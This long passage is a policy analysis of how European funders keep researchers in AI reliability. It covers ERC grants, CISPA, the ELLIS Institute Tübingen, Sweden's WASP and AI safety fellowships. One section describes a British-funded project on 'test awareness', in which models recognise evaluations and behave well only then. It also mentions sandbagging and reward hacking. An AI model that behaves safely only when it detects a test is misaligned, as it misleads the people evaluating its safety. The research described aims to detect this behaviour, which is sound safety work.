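The EU has responded to the demand with more money. Its Choose Europe for Science initiative began in May 2025 with €500 million, mainly because of political pressure on US universities. On 3 December 2026, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced another €700 million for the ERC, bringing the package to €1.85 billion, as The Brussels Times reported. Mediafax's *Mai mulți bani pentru cercetători în Europa*, a Romanian news report, lists the package's main parts.

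| Part of the package | Amount | For newcomers or people already in Europe? |
|---|---|---|
| Initial package, May 2025 | €500 million | both |
| Extra ERC funding, December 2026 | €700 million | both; no published split |
| ERA Chairs, for recruiting senior researchers | €240 million | mainly newcomers |
| Extra Marie Curie funding, October 2026 | over €210 million | both |
| Research infrastructure | €82 million | both, indirectly |
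| Marie Curie "Choose Europe" call for 2027 | €51 million | both, with longer-term jobs |

These items add up to about €1.78 billion, so the list is not quite complete. The last row, which accounts for less than 3% of the package, comes closest to paying for retention. The pilot for this scheme offered longer fellowships and encouraged host institutions to provide longer-term jobs, according to Pichard (2025), an EU funding specialist at the Institut Pasteur in Paris.

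ERC winners who move to Europe can ask for up to €2 million on top of the normal grant to set up a laboratory or a team. A specialist coming from Boston could therefore get €3.5 million with a Starting Grant, while an equally good colleague in Munich gets €1.5 million. The difference is partly justified because moving a laboratory is expensive. But a verification researcher who needs little equipment could spend much of the extra money on staff, and her colleague in Munich might reasonably wonder whether she would have received more by working in America first.

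Few ERC grant winners have come from outside Europe so far. *EU Starting Grants reshape research with €705m for early-career scientists* (The Brussels Times) reports that 21 of the 421 Starting Grant winners in 2026 will move from outside Europe, up from 11 the year before. *Sharp rise in ERC advanced grant applications from outside Europe* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports 13 such moves among 319 Advanced Grant winners. About 95% of winners across the two schemes were already in Europe, so in practice the ERC's ordinary budget does far more to keep researchers than to attract them.

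Most of the recent increase in Starting Grant applications came from people already working in Europe, many of whom probably needed the money to stay in research. Applications from outside the EU and its associated countries rose by 41.5%, less than the total, so their share fell. Von der Leyen presented the surge in demand as proof that Europe was becoming a magnet for talent. Her claim fits the Marie Curie fellowships better, since applications from outside rose by 149% in two years and now make up more than 40% of the total.

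The extra €700 million could improve the odds considerably if enough of it went to Starting Grants. To restore the 8.8% success rate, the ERC would have to fund about 675 of the 7,710 applicants, 302 more than planned. At the planned average of €1.59 million, the cost would be

$$302 \times 1.59 \approx 480$$

million euros. That would use up more than two-thirds of the new money in one year, and Plus grants and relocation funding have to come out of the same sum.

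Member states have added over 110 schemes of their own, worth at least €1 billion. About 30 of these had selected more than 1,500 researchers by December, including 340 through programmes that governments created or strengthened in 2025 to attract people from abroad. Some schemes offer tenure-track or long-term posts, which might do more for retention than another grant. The Commission has also proposed a European Research Act. Tech.eu reports that it would make doctorates from one member state automatically valid in the others and speed up visas for foreign researchers who win European grants.

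### Three grant holders and their teams

Marta Kwiatkowska, a computer scientist at Oxford, has held two Advanced Grants. The first, VERIWARE, began in 2010 and paid for methods of verifying the software in everyday devices, including heart pacemakers. In 2017 she and three colleagues published an early method for checking whether small changes to an image could make a neural network misclassify it. Her second grant, FUN2MODEL, began in 2019 and paid for research on guarantees for deep learning. Kwiatkowska stayed at Oxford. The 2017 paper's lead author, Xiaowei Huang, became a professor in Liverpool and continued to work on the safety of neural networks. Another co-author, Min Wu, later did verification research at Stanford.

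Thomas Henzinger works at the Institute of Science and Technology Austria, near Vienna. His Advanced Grant VAMOS, from the ERC's 2020 call, pays for research on runtime verification, which uses monitors to warn of dangerous behaviour. It also helped fund a 2023 paper on training neural networks that provably withstand small changes to their inputs. Mathias Lechner and Đorđe Žikelić, who co-wrote the paper, had done their doctorates at the institute. Lechner went to MIT and co-founded Liquid AI, an American company, and Žikelić took a post at Singapore Management University, while Henzinger has stayed in Austria.

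Martin Vechev's Starting Grant at ETH Zurich, BIGCODE, funded research on programs that learn from large collections of existing code. While he held it, his group also became one of the best known for verifying neural networks, a different subject. Vechev kept his chair, co-founded companies and helped to create INSAIT, an AI institute in Sofia. Gagandeep Singh, who developed several of the group's verification methods as a doctoral student, is now at the University of Illinois.

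All three leaders have stayed in Europe and in public research. Of the five younger researchers, only Huang has stayed in Europe, though most of the others still work at universities. Five prominent people are not a representative sample, and American universities recruit hardest from this group. The leaders had secure posts and other funding, so they might have stayed without the ERC.

### The leader and the team

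The ERC's own job figures suggest how short the posts in these teams are. UKRO expects the 421 Starting Grants of 2026 to create more than 2,700 jobs, while The Brussels Times gives more than 3,000. If the winners spent all €705 million on salaries and overheads, at €75,000 per researcher, each of 2,700 jobs would last

$$\frac{705{,}000{,}000}{1.25 \times 75{,}000 \times 2{,}700} \approx 2.8 \text{ years}$$

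on average. With 3,000 jobs the figure drops to 2.5 years. Doctoral students may cost less, which would allow longer contracts, but equipment and the leader's own salary also come out of the grant. A five-year grant thus seems to give most team members about as much time as an ordinary project would.

The leader may also have a fixed-term contract, as many in Germany do, but she can take the grant to another university, and universities want to hire people who have won one.

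Group leaders can already offer longer contracts. With five years of funding, a leader could hire two postdocs for the full term instead of four for half of it. Many prefer to hire more people because their next application depends on results, and some doctoral students and postdocs want to move on after three years anyway. A seven-year Plus grant would make longer contracts easier, but its rules don't require them.

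Supporters can also argue that ERC groups are meant to have turnover. A group trains people who later start their own groups, as Huang did in Liverpool, and one that kept everybody would soon have no room for students. This argument is convincing as long as there are posts for the people who leave. If the only openings are at frontier labs or in America, Europe pays for the training and others get most of the benefit.

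Former team members can now apply for their own Starting Grants as soon as they finish their doctorates, but at a success rate of 4.8%, very few will get one. Besides copying the Howard Hughes taper, the ERC could ask hosts to promise at least one permanent research post with each Plus grant. Small universities would struggle to afford this, so the condition might push even more of the money towards rich ones.

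### The freedom to leave the subject

An ERC grant doesn't commit anyone to AI reliability. A specialist who has used one to verify braking controllers can write her next proposal about quantum computing, and the ERC will judge it only on its quality. The ERC may even encourage her to leave the field, because its panels look for ground-breaking projects. Much of the work that regulators need is repetitive, such as testing each new model for known faults or keeping a verification tool up to date, so an ambitious researcher would be unwise to propose five years of it.

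But the same freedom brings people into the subject. Vechev won his grant for research on code, and Kwiatkowska had worked for years on other kinds of software before turning to neural networks. In 2010 no official could have written a sensible call for proposals on verifying neural networks, because hardly anyone was using them in safety-critical products. When the need appeared, established groups could apply their methods to neural networks without waiting for a call.

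Free choice of subject also helps when a plan goes out of date, as ARIA's did, because an ERC grant holder can change direction herself and keep her team. If she had to keep to her original subject, she might stay in AI reliability only nominally, doing work that had become useless, or leave for a company where she could study something more interesting.

No one seems to have counted how many grant holders enter or leave AI reliability. Safety papers have multiplied quickly at the leading machine-learning conferences, so more grant holders are probably entering the field than leaving it. For now, their freedom to change topic looks like a smaller problem than their team members' short contracts. A government would most want its specialists to stay if AI reliability went out of fashion, and the freedom to change topic could then become a bigger problem.

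A funder could guard against this by limiting grants to AI reliability and letting researchers choose their problems within it. Verification specialists could then switch from cameras to language models without reapplying, but could not switch to quantum computing. The ERC is poorly suited to run such a scheme because its grants have no predetermined priorities, and much of their reputation comes from that.

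## Institutes with long-term budgets: CISPA and the ELLIS Institute Tübingen

The ERC lets applicants choose their subject, whereas an institute with a recurring budget can commit to one subject for decades and still let its researchers choose their own problems within it. Two German institutes do this, CISPA in Saarbrücken mainly with public core funding and the ELLIS Institute Tübingen mainly with money from a private foundation. Both employ specialists in AI reliability, but only CISPA has its own path to a permanent post.

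### How a recurring budget becomes a permanent post

An employer can safely sign a permanent contract only if it expects to have the money for the salary every year. A three-year project grant is too short to justify that expectation, but core funding can, even without a legal guarantee, if governments have renewed it for years and seem likely to continue. A large institute can also spread the risk. If one of forty groups loses a grant, the institute can pay that group's staff from its general budget for a while, much as American laboratories with a second R01 grant could.

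Even so, institutes make only some of their posts permanent. Suppose an institute receives €10 million a year and each researcher costs €75,000, so it can pay 133 people. If salaries rise by 3% and the budget stays the same, it can pay only 129. If 60 of the researchers are permanent, the institute can cover the raises by not replacing four temporary ones. If all 133 were permanent, it would have nobody it could easily let go. Temporary staff therefore still bear much of the risk, although their employer's budget is secure.

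Tenure track is the usual way to decide who gets a permanent post. The employer hires a researcher for a fixed term and reserves a permanent post for her if she passes an evaluation. The Technical University of Munich, for example, says its assistant professors usually have six years before the evaluation. The main advantage over an ordinary temporary contract is that she can stay by meeting a standard, without having to beat dozens of other applicants when a chair happens to fall vacant.

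### CISPA's budget

CISPA is a non-profit company owned by the federal government, which pays 90% of its core funding, and the state of Saarland, which pays 10%. It belongs to the Helmholtz Association, Germany's largest research organisation. According to CISPA's audited accounts, *Bilanz zum 31. Dezember 2025*, its core funding was €56.3 million in 2025, up from €38.8 million two years earlier. Project grants added €10.7 million, or 16% of the total. The Helmholtz Association's *Zahlen und Fakten* (2025) reports that its centres as a whole raised 36% of their 2024 budget from outside funders, so CISPA depends on grants much less than the other centres do.

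CISPA had 705 employees at the end of 2025, including 43 leading researchers, whom it calls faculty. Its research covers both security and formal verification. Rayna Dimitrova has an ERC grant for generating programs automatically from specifications, Yang Zhang studies ways to check the safety guarantees of AI systems while protecting private data, and Franziska Boenisch works on preventing large AI models from leaking private data. At most universities, these three might well belong to different departments. There seems to be no count of how often CISPA's verification and security groups work together.

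Helmholtz centres normally receive their core funding through research programmes, which outside experts review every seven years. The Helmholtz Association's *Program-Oriented Funding* describes a two-stage process in which reviewers judge past research and then proposals for the next funding period, which runs from 2028 to 2035. The association's senate then recommends to the federal and state governments how much each programme should get.

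CISPA hasn't joined this system yet. While it was growing, its funders set the budget every year. It went through the first stage of review in June 2025, when experts from Cornell, ETH Zurich and other universities read a long report and spent three days at the centre. They judged its achievements, originality and international standing, and gave it the top grade throughout, as CISPA (2025) announced in a press release.

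The grades led to a large increase in CISPA's funding. *Major funding decision* (Klöckner, 2026) reports that the two governments have agreed to raise it permanently by about €45 million a year from 2029/30, once they have included the money in Helmholtz's regular funding. The increase equals 80% of CISPA's core funding in 2025.

### How secure core funding is

In 2024 CISPA nearly lost a quarter of its operating money for reasons unrelated to its research. The Bundestag was withholding that share from Helmholtz centres until they could show that they were about to spend the rest, and the budget committee then had to release it. When the governing coalition collapsed that November, it was unclear at first whether the committee would still decide. According to CISPA's *Jahresabschluss und Lagebericht für das Geschäftsjahr 2024*, losing the money would have meant heavy cuts to research and,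 in the end, to jobs. The rule also penalised centres for winning ERC grants, because the EU pays part of each grant in advance, and these payments counted as unspent money and delayed the release. The government lifted the freeze in 2025.

CISPA's AI programme shows how uncertain funding can hinder hiring. The programme began in 2023 and pays for groups working on trustworthy AI, among other subjects. Its funders decided only in June 2025 to make it permanent, at €7.35 million a year from 2026. This was a quarter less than the roughly €9.8 million it had for 2025, although reviewers had given the programme the top grade. CISPA could not spend all of the 2025 money because it had not known whether the funding would continue. Core funding helps retention only if the institute knows about it early enough to offer people contracts.

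CISPA can carry some unspent money into the next year, which a university group on a project grant usually cannot do. It took €18.2 million into 2026, of which €6.7 million was advance payment for projects. The rest could in principle keep many people employed between grants, but the funders limit these reserves and may cut the budget of a centre that exceeds the limit.

### Five years to a permanent contract

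CISPA's *Tenure-Track Faculty in all areas related to Information Security and Artificial Intelligence*, a job advertisement from 2025, describes the path to a permanent post. A new group leader gets a five-year tenure track, three full-time research posts for her group and money for expenses. She teaches one course a semester. A mentor meets her regularly, and a committee tells her halfway through whether she is making enough progress. In the fifth year, the centre evaluates her research, her leadership, her ability to win outside grants and her service to the field. If she passes, she gets a permanent contract equivalent to a full professorship; otherwise, she gets one more year to find another job.

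At €75,000 a year each, the three posts cost about €1.1 million over five years. An ERC Starting Grant of €1.5 million leaves €1.2 million after overheads, and most applicants don't win one. CISPA gives every new group leader nearly that much without requiring a separate proposal. Group leaders still have to write some proposals, because grants count towards tenure.

A researcher can apply as soon as she has her doctorate and could have a permanent post five years later. German academics usually wait much longer for a first professorship.

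Pay starts at about €6,800 a month, or €82,000 a year. A frontier lab would probably offer more, but a public centre can sometimes exceed the public pay scale for someone it badly wants to keep. CISPA paid its founding director a salary of about €533,000 in 2025, though it could hardly pay that much to all 43.

The permanent posts in the advertisement are for group leaders, who make up 6% of the staff. CISPA doesn't seem to have published how many of its other researchers have temporary contracts, but across German public research institutes, most researchers under 40 with doctorates do. A postdoc in one of these groups has a better-funded employer than she would at most universities, but not necessarily a longer contract.

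### Who leaves CISPA

The accounts show how many leading researchers CISPA hired and lost.

| Leading researchers | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| At the start of the year | 40 | 41 |
| Hired | 3 | 7 |
| Left | 2 | 5 |
| At the end of the year | 41 | 43 |
| Received a permanent post | 4 | 4 |

Seven departures from two starting groups of 40 and 41 give an annual rate of

$$\frac{7}{40+41} \approx 8.6\%$$

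If this rate continued, 44 of every 100 leading researchers would still be at CISPA after nine years. In the earlier calculation, 63 of every 100 researchers in permanent posts remained if 5% left each year, and 39 if 10% did. CISPA's figure falls between these two, despite its budget, research posts and tenure track.

The figures cover only two years and combine people who failed an evaluation with people whom other institutions recruited. Researchers who leave CISPA may also stay in public research. The only destination given in the accounts is the Technical University of Munich, where one leading researcher moved in 2025. CISPA has since opened a small site there, and the two institutions had already agreed on joint appointments, so this researcher may still work for both. A group leader in Hannover left in 2024, but their destination is unclear.

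There are no published figures for the doctoral students and postdocs, who are far more numerous. CISPA encourages some of them to start companies, and in 2025 it supported three teams with a one-year fellowship to develop a business idea. A founder who sells tools for testing AI leaves public-interest research but keeps working on the subject and, at least at first, stays in Europe.

### The ELLIS Institute Tübingen

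In January 2022 the foundation of Hans-Werner Hector, a co-founder of the software company SAP, agreed to give €100 million over ten years to start the ELLIS Institute. The state of Baden-Württemberg added €25 million and promised a building and administrative support, according to Cyber Valley's *First ELLIS Institute in Tübingen gets go-ahead*. Together these contributions average €12.5 million a year. The institute calls the gift an endowment, which often means capital that an institution invests to live on the returns, but the founding agreement describes money for ten years. If the institute spends the gift over those ten years, it will need a new source of income in the early 2030s. If it had kept the €100 million as capital and earned 4%, it could have spent €4 million a year indefinitely, enough for a much smaller institute.

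In its call for applications, the ELLIS Institute Tübingen (2025) offered principal investigators a great deal of freedom, with an initial six-year term, no teaching, few administrative duties and generous funding for staff and equipment. They can also hold a second appointment at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, which has a tenure-track option. Outstanding senior candidates can instead become professors at the University of Tübingen. A permanent post therefore depends on a neighbouring institution with a permanent public budget. ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *Administrative Staff Member (m/f/d)* advertises an administrative post with an initial ten-year contract, four years longer than the initial term for principal investigators.

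Three of its groups work on AI safety. Jonas Geiping joined from the University of Maryland in October 2023, according to the German science news service idw, and his group works on safe and efficient machine learning. Maksym Andriushchenko joined in September 2025 and studies the safety of AI agents and ways to evaluate them. Sahar Abdelnabi joined in October 2025, and her group works on agents that people can steer and that cooperate safely with one another. All three also lead independent research groups at the Max Planck institute. If they started on the usual terms, Geiping's first six years end in October 2029 and the others' in autumn 2031.

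### Five researchers on a two-year British grant

In February 2026 the three group leaders won a grant from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. According to ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety* (2026), the grant pays five researchers at the institute to work full time for two years on test awareness, a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. The money comes through the Alignment Project, an international research fund led by the British government's AI Security Institute.

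Test awareness matters because it can make a dangerous model look safe. Suppose a model behaves dangerously in a share $u$ of real situations, recognises a share $d$ of tests, and always behaves well when it recognises one. The testers will then measure a rate of

$$m = (1-d)\,u$$

If the model behaves dangerously in 10% of real situations and recognises 80% of tests, the testers will see dangerous behaviour in only 2% of tests. They can't correct the figure without knowing $d$. Running more tests of the same kind wouldn't help, because the model would recognise those too.

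The team plans to publish tools for measuring and reducing the problem. Its benchmarks are meant to measure how well a model distinguishes tests from real use. It will also publish instructions for training "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately give a fault so they can study it under controlled conditions. Researchers use probes to look for signs of test awareness in a model's internal activity, and steering to change that activity. A tester could combine them by training a model to behave well only in tests, checking whether a probe detects this, and then steering the model to treat a test as real use. If its behaviour gets worse, the original test was misleading. The techniques could also help catch models that deliberately underperform in evaluations or exploit the way developers reward them during training.

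Two years may be enough to build a first set of tools, but a German doctorate usually takes much longer, so a doctoral student on this grant would need other money to finish. The grant will probably end in early 2028, and somebody will have to keep updating the tools after that as models change.

The institute could probably have afforded the work itself. At €75,000 each, five researchers cost €375,000 a year before overheads, about 3% of its average annual budget. But each principal investigator has a limited budget, and an outside grant lets the three investigators hire five people without taking money from anyone else. It also connects them with a government institute that tests frontier models. The disadvantage is that a British ministry's timetable now determines how long part of a German institute's safety work has secure funding.

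The five researchers still have a better chance of staying than a postdoc whose small university group depends on a single grant. All three leaders' first terms should outlast the British funding, Geiping's by more than a year and the others' by more than three. The leaders could use their own budgets to keep some of the five, though the institute hasn't announced a commitment to this.

| | CISPA | ELLIS Institute Tübingen | British grant to the ELLIS Institute |
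|---|---|---|---|
| Money | €56.3 million core funding in 2025 | €125 million over ten years | no published amount |
| Length | no end date; budget set yearly so far | founding gift for ten years; leaders start with six | two years |
| Employer | CISPA | the institute, with possible joint appointments | the institute |
| Renewal | institute: external review; leaders: tenure evaluation | no published rule for a second term | none announced |
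| When the money ends | one extra year after a failed tenure evaluation | new donor, state or partner institution has to pay | institute or another funder has to pay |
| Who stayed | seven leading researchers left in about two years | too early to tell | still running |

### Do permanent posts keep newcomers out?

A permanent post filled today may not open again for decades. If an institute has $N$ permanent posts and each holder stays for $T$ years, it can expect $N/T$ vacancies a year once it stops growing. CISPA has aimed for 60 leading researchers, and their average age is below 40. If each stayed for 30 years, the centre would have

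$$\frac{60}{30} = 2$$

vacancies a year, for all of security, verification and AI. At the recent departure rate of 8.6% it would have about five. The better an institute is at keeping its leading researchers, the fewer young ones it can promote.

So far CISPA has had room for newcomers mostly because people left. Of the ten leading researchers it hired in 2024 and 2025, seven replaced someone who had left and only three were additions. Its core funding was due to level off in 2026, and CISPA warns that staff planning will have to change as a result. A growing centre always has some approved posts it hasn't filled yet, and it can spend those salaries on something else until the posts are full. The extra €45 million a year will bring another round of hiring, but it only postpones the problem. Many of the new leaders will be of similar age and could retire at about the same time in the 2050s.

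CISPA's main safeguard is tenure evaluation, which prevents researchers whose first five years were disappointing from getting permanent posts. However, it can't show whether a researcher's methods will still be useful fifteen years later, which is a serious weakness in AI. It is also unclear how strict the evaluation is. Eight people received permanent posts in two years, but CISPA doesn't seem to publish how many failed.

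The ELLIS Institute starts researchers on six-year terms, which keeps posts open for newcomers. But it also means that a safety researcher in her fourth year has to start looking for her next job, unless she is on the Max Planck tenure track.

The University of Tübingen's *Early Career Research Group Leader for Machine Learning in Science* also gives group leaders six years, but guarantees those who pass the final evaluation a permanent job as a staff scientist if they need one. They would teach and earn less than before. The university can then give the leadership post to somebody younger without losing the specialist. This would suit verification well, because much of the work is maintaining complicated software that only a few people understand. Ambitious researchers might still leave, since few people who have led a group want to go back to working in someone else's.

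### Keeping an institute on its subject

An institute with secure funding can gradually move away from the work its funders wanted. CISPA's projects in 2025 included treatment for hepatitis D, predictions for stroke patients, and language models for languages with little training data, which Apple funded with more than €900,000. Some of its medical projects are about protecting patients' data, which fits its purpose, but others have a weaker connection to security.

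CISPA's research shows little sign of a large shift so far. The share of its conference papers that appeared at six leading security and cryptography conferences fell from about 34% in 2023 to about 31% in 2025. Much of its other research is in verification, software testing or machine learning, so a lower share isn't necessarily a bad sign for AI reliability. CISPA deliberately expanded beyond its original subject with the AI programme, which brought in people who study attacks on AI models.

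External review is supposed to prevent drift, but the three criteria of the 2025 review measure quality, so an excellent paper on hepatitis could score well on achievement, originality and reputation. The second stage of Helmholtz's procedure is a better check because reviewers compare each programme's plans with the government's research goals. It works only if a poor result reduces funding. In 2005 Germany's federal audit office complained that the procedure had shifted hardly any money between Helmholtz centres. That criticism is old, and CISPA's planned increase suggests that good reviews now bring rewards, but it doesn't show whether bad reviews lead to cuts.

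The ELLIS Institute recruits in every area of machine learning and has made no comparable commitment to a subject. Its three safety groups exist because three safety researchers did well in open competition. If they left, the institute would be free to replace them with specialists in robotics or biology. A funder who wanted lasting work on AI reliability in Tübingen would have to pay for posts in that subject.

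### What one site takes from others

A rich institute can also weaken its neighbours. Europe gained a specialist when Geiping came from Maryland, but not when the ELLIS Institute Tübingen recruited Jakob Macke, who was already a leading figure in machine learning in Tübingen, though he may well do better work in his new position. Smaller universities may not be able to compete with six years of generous funding and no teaching, and if they lose their lecturers, they will train fewer of the students whom the institutes later want to hire.

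Governments also tend to fund research centres that are already successful. Baden-Württemberg had spent over €370 million on Cyber Valley, the AI research cluster around Tübingen and Stuttgart, by the time the ELLIS Institute opened, according to idw (2024). Saarland has committed up to €350 million to a new CISPA campus in St. Ingbert, about six times the centre's core funding for 2025. The campus should open in 2029 and will bring together all of CISPA's staff in Saarland. The money comes from a state fund for economic change, so it might never have gone to researchers in Vienna or Munich. But buildings on this scale make it harder to move the work elsewhere later.

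Concentrating researchers in one centre has advantages. A specialist at CISPA can consult colleagues in cryptography, software testing and machine learning without setting up a consortium, and the centre's help may make it easier for her partner to find a job nearby. A large centre can also pay for engineers and administrators whom a group of three couldn't afford.

CISPA responds to the drain on other places by sharing some of its people. Several of its researchers can supervise doctorates at the University of Hamburg, where their lectures are part of the computer science degree. It also runs small sites at or near partner universities, so specialists can work for CISPA without moving to Saarland. In 2025 it had 13 researchers in Hannover, seven in Dortmund and five in Stuttgart, together less than 4% of its staff.

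## Foundations and donors: Sweden's WASP and the funders of AI safety

The ELLIS Institute Tübingen began with a private gift covering ten years. In Sweden, the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation has funded AI research on a much larger scale since 2015 through the Wallenberg AI, Autonomous Systems and Software Program (WASP), which pays universities to train and hire researchers. Other donors fund AI safety directly, often by paying one person for a few months. A fellow in AI safety may therefore have to look for another job soon after starting, while a professor hired with WASP money can plan years ahead.

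### An end date that keeps moving

WASP started with SEK 1.8 billion and was due to end in 2025. It planned to admit 200 doctoral students and recruit 16 senior researchers. The foundation has since repeatedly increased the funding and extended the programme, according to WASP's report on its first ten years (WASP, 2025).

| Year | Total budget | Planned end |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | SEK 1.8 billion | 2025 |
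| 2019 | SEK 5.5 billion | 2029 |
| By 2022 | SEK 6.2 billion | 2031 |
| 2025 | SEK 6.5 billion | 2031 |
| 2026 | SEK 7.2 billion | at least 2034 |

The current total is roughly €650 million at about 11 kronor to the euro, which averages about €33 million a year over twenty years. According to WASP, the foundation gives SEK 6.2 billion of the total, and the partner universities and Swedish industry provide the rest. CISPA's core funding for 2025 was higher than WASP's yearly average, and WASP has to cover AI, robotics and much of software research at eight universities.

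The foundation's board decides on extensions years before the programme is due to end. In 2019, when the programme still had seven years to run, the board added three years and nearly SEK 1.3 billion, according to WASP's *Expansion of Sweden's largest research project*. The extension to 2031 came with about eight years left. ELSA's extension became public less than three months before the grant was due to end. A Swedish university hiring for a WASP project in 2026 knows that the programme should last another eight years, longer than most doctorates take.

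### What a recruitment package pays for

A standard WASP package covers a new professor's salary for four years, one or two doctoral students for four years each, and two postdocs for two years each. Counted in years of one researcher's work, it pays for

$$4 + (4 \text{ or } 8) + 2 \times 2 = 12 \text{ to } 16$$

An ERC Starting Grant pays for about 16 at the salary assumed earlier, so the two are worth roughly the same. The foundation also bought a supercomputer, Berzelius, which gives WASP researchers computing power that many university groups lack.

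Universities hire through open calls, at every level from assistant to full professor. WASP aims to bring people to Sweden rather than move them between Swedish universities, so it avoids some of the poaching that a rich institute can cause at home. It may still draw researchers away from other European countries, and Europe gains nothing when a verification specialist moves from Vienna to Lund.

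After four years, the university has to pay the professor's salary itself. Many recruits have won other grants by then. Jens Sjölund, who joined Uppsala University on a WASP package, says it let him start a group at once and that the group's early results led to later grants. Growing this quickly also raises a department's costs. A computing professor at Umeå says her department needed matching funds to manage its higher staff costs.

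As on an ERC grant, postdocs get less security than the professors who hire them, because their funding lasts only two years.

WASP had recruited 83 senior researchers by May 2026, but it doesn't seem to have published how many of them still work in Sweden. That figure would be the best test of the packages, since the earliest ones ran out years ago.

The same foundation runs a person-based scheme for early-career researchers in all subjects, the Wallenberg Academy Fellows. Fellows receive five years of funding and can apply for a second five-year period, which an ERC grant does not offer. The Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation's *Long-term research grants awarded to 27 new Wallenberg Academy Fellows* (2025) reports 288 fellows since 2012 and total funding of just over SEK 3.2 billion, or about €1 million per fellow.

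### Verification and security within WASP

WASP's directors describe much of its work in nearly the same words that define AI reliability research. *WASP*, an article on the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation's website, quotes them as saying that the work is "a lot about ensuring that systems work as intended". The software branch includes testing and verification of AI and autonomous systems, as well as security and privacy. Zenseact, a Swedish company that develops software for automated driving, is building methods from WASP doctoral research into the simulations it uses to test that software.

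Only cybersecurity has its own budget. WASP set aside SEK 180 million for it from the donation that extended the programme to 2031. This was a quarter of the donation but less than 3% of WASP's total budget at the time. After a call in 2023, WASP funded five projects with up to SEK 20 million each over five years.

A project of that size has about €360,000 a year. In WASP's first round of team grants, each team had four to six established researchers. If the cybersecurity teams are similar, each established researcher has between €60,000 and €90,000 a year, enough to employ about one more person. ELSA's typical partner had about the same amount. The WASP projects run two years longer than ELSA was originally meant to, and the longer duration matters more to a doctoral student than the yearly amount.

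It is unclear how much of WASP counts as AI reliability research. According to WASP, nine doctoral students were due to defend their theses in October 2026. One had studied privacy in machine learning under attack, and another the testing of tools that analyse source code. A third thesis has alignment and interpretability in its title, while most of the others concern radar, computer vision or similar subjects. One month is a small sample, but it suggests that reliability is a minority interest in WASP, a broad programme that never promised to concentrate on it.

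### What the international advisers found

The foundation appoints an international board of scientists to review WASP. According to WASP, Richard Murray, the board's chair in 2017, said no other programme had comparable funding, such a long commitment and such good ties to industry. In 2021 the board again praised "excellent progress on many fronts", as WASP (2021) reported. It also wanted more effort on gender balance and a higher profile for the programme.

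WASP seems to have acted on the first of these requests. The share of its recruits from the under-represented gender rose from 17% before it set up a diversity group in 2021 to 26% from 2022 to 2025. But these accounts of the reviews are WASP's own summaries, and the full reports don't seem to be public, so the board may have made more serious criticisms that outsiders cannot see. For CISPA, at least the grades and their effect on the budget are known.

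### Where WASP's doctorates work

WASP aims for 600 doctorates, at least 150 of them by industrial students, who are employed by a company and split their time between it and a university. *Summer letter from WASP program director* (Loutfi, June 2026) reported 280 completed doctorates and 488 active students.

In April 2026, WASP followed up on 236 of these graduates and found that 62% worked in industry, 35% were in academia and 72% lived in Sweden. Of those in Sweden, 74% worked in industry. These percentages give the following approximate numbers.

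| | Industry | Academia | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In Sweden | 126 | 44 | 0 | 170 |
| Abroad | 20 | 39 | 7 | 66 |
| Total | 146 | 83 | 7 | 236 |

Most graduates stayed in Sweden, but fewer than one in five stayed in Swedish academia. Those who went abroad were more likely to be academics than those who stayed. Some of them are probably postdocs who will come back, as Rebekka Wohlrab did. She took her doctorate at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, went to Carnegie Mellon on a WASP scholarship and returned to Chalmers as an assistant professor.

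The share of WASP graduates in academia may well fall. WASP had only 112 graduates by the end of 2023 (WASP, 2024), so more than half of the people in the follow-up had held their doctorates for less than two and a half years. In Germany, the share of doctorate holders working in public research keeps falling for years after the doctorate.

These results are good by WASP's own standards, since it set out to supply Swedish industry with specialists, and many of its students already worked for a company when they started. They are weak evidence about retention in AI reliability research, because the follow-up did not cover graduates' subjects. Lars Svensson, for instance, wrote his thesis on how self-driving cars and trucks should steer in critical situations. He now runs a forestry automation company with another WASP graduate. Both have stayed in Sweden, but Svensson has probably left research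 on safe cars.

WASP also pays for postdocs in companies. It points out that an academic career usually requires moving abroad for two years, which people with families often can't do, and that this affects women more. An industrial postdoc lets such people stay in Sweden and keep doing research.

### From a short fellowship to a job

AI safety donors mostly want to bring new people into the field quickly. Newcomers usually enter through a fellowship, a short paid research stay with an experienced mentor.

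Pivotal, a fellowship in London, lasts nine weeks. Fellows get £6,000 to £8,000, plus meals, computing and help with travel and housing, and they work in an office alongside other AI safety researchers. They don't need a degree, and past fellows have included first-year undergraduates and people with doctorates. MATS, a larger fellowship with places in Berkeley and London, lasts ten to twelve weeks. For autumn 2026 it offered $5,000 a month, plus $8,000 a month for computing, which many university groups could not match.

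After the core programme, a fellow with a promising project can apply for an extension of up to six months. Pivotal reported in late 2025 that 70% of the fellows who applied in its latest cohort had received one. A few months later, it put the figure for its last cohort at about 90%. Both percentages count only fellows who applied, and Pivotal doesn't seem to publish how many didn't.

Even with a full extension, a fellow has about eight months of funding. After that she needs another grant or a job at a company, government institute or charity. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go*, an analysis of more than 600 profiles from nine fellowships, found that about 11% of fellows went on to another fellowship.

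These fellowships suit someone who wants to find out whether she likes the work and is good at it. A mathematician in Warsaw can try AI safety for nine weeks without giving up her doctorate, and a mentor can get to know her before anyone offers her a longer contract. The fellowships are less useful to a 35-year-old verification specialist whose contract in Munich has just ended. She already knows the field, and after eight months she would have to look for funding again.

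### Where fellows are years later

MATS has trained 446 fellows. It says that about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security and about 10% have co-founded AI safety start-ups. If the 80% figure is right, few academic programmes keep as large a share of their people in one subject.

The best description of how MATS arrived at such a figure comes from an earlier survey. According to utilistrutil (2024), in *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, 72 people answered, or 46% of the alumni of the first four programmes. Of these, 78% were doing alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims that people intend. That is about 56 people out of roughly 157 alumni. If none of those who didn't answer worked in the field, the true share was

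$$\frac{56}{157} \approx 36\%$$

and if all of them did, it was about 90%. The truth is presumably somewhere between, and probably below 78%, since people who have left a field have less reason to answer a survey about it.

The survey also shows how hard it is to say who has stayed in AI safety. MATS listed three alumni as working on AI capabilities, which means making AI more powerful. Two of them worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, and one of those two also worked on alignment. By one definition both have left AI safety, but others would say that safety researchers are needed most on a company's training team.

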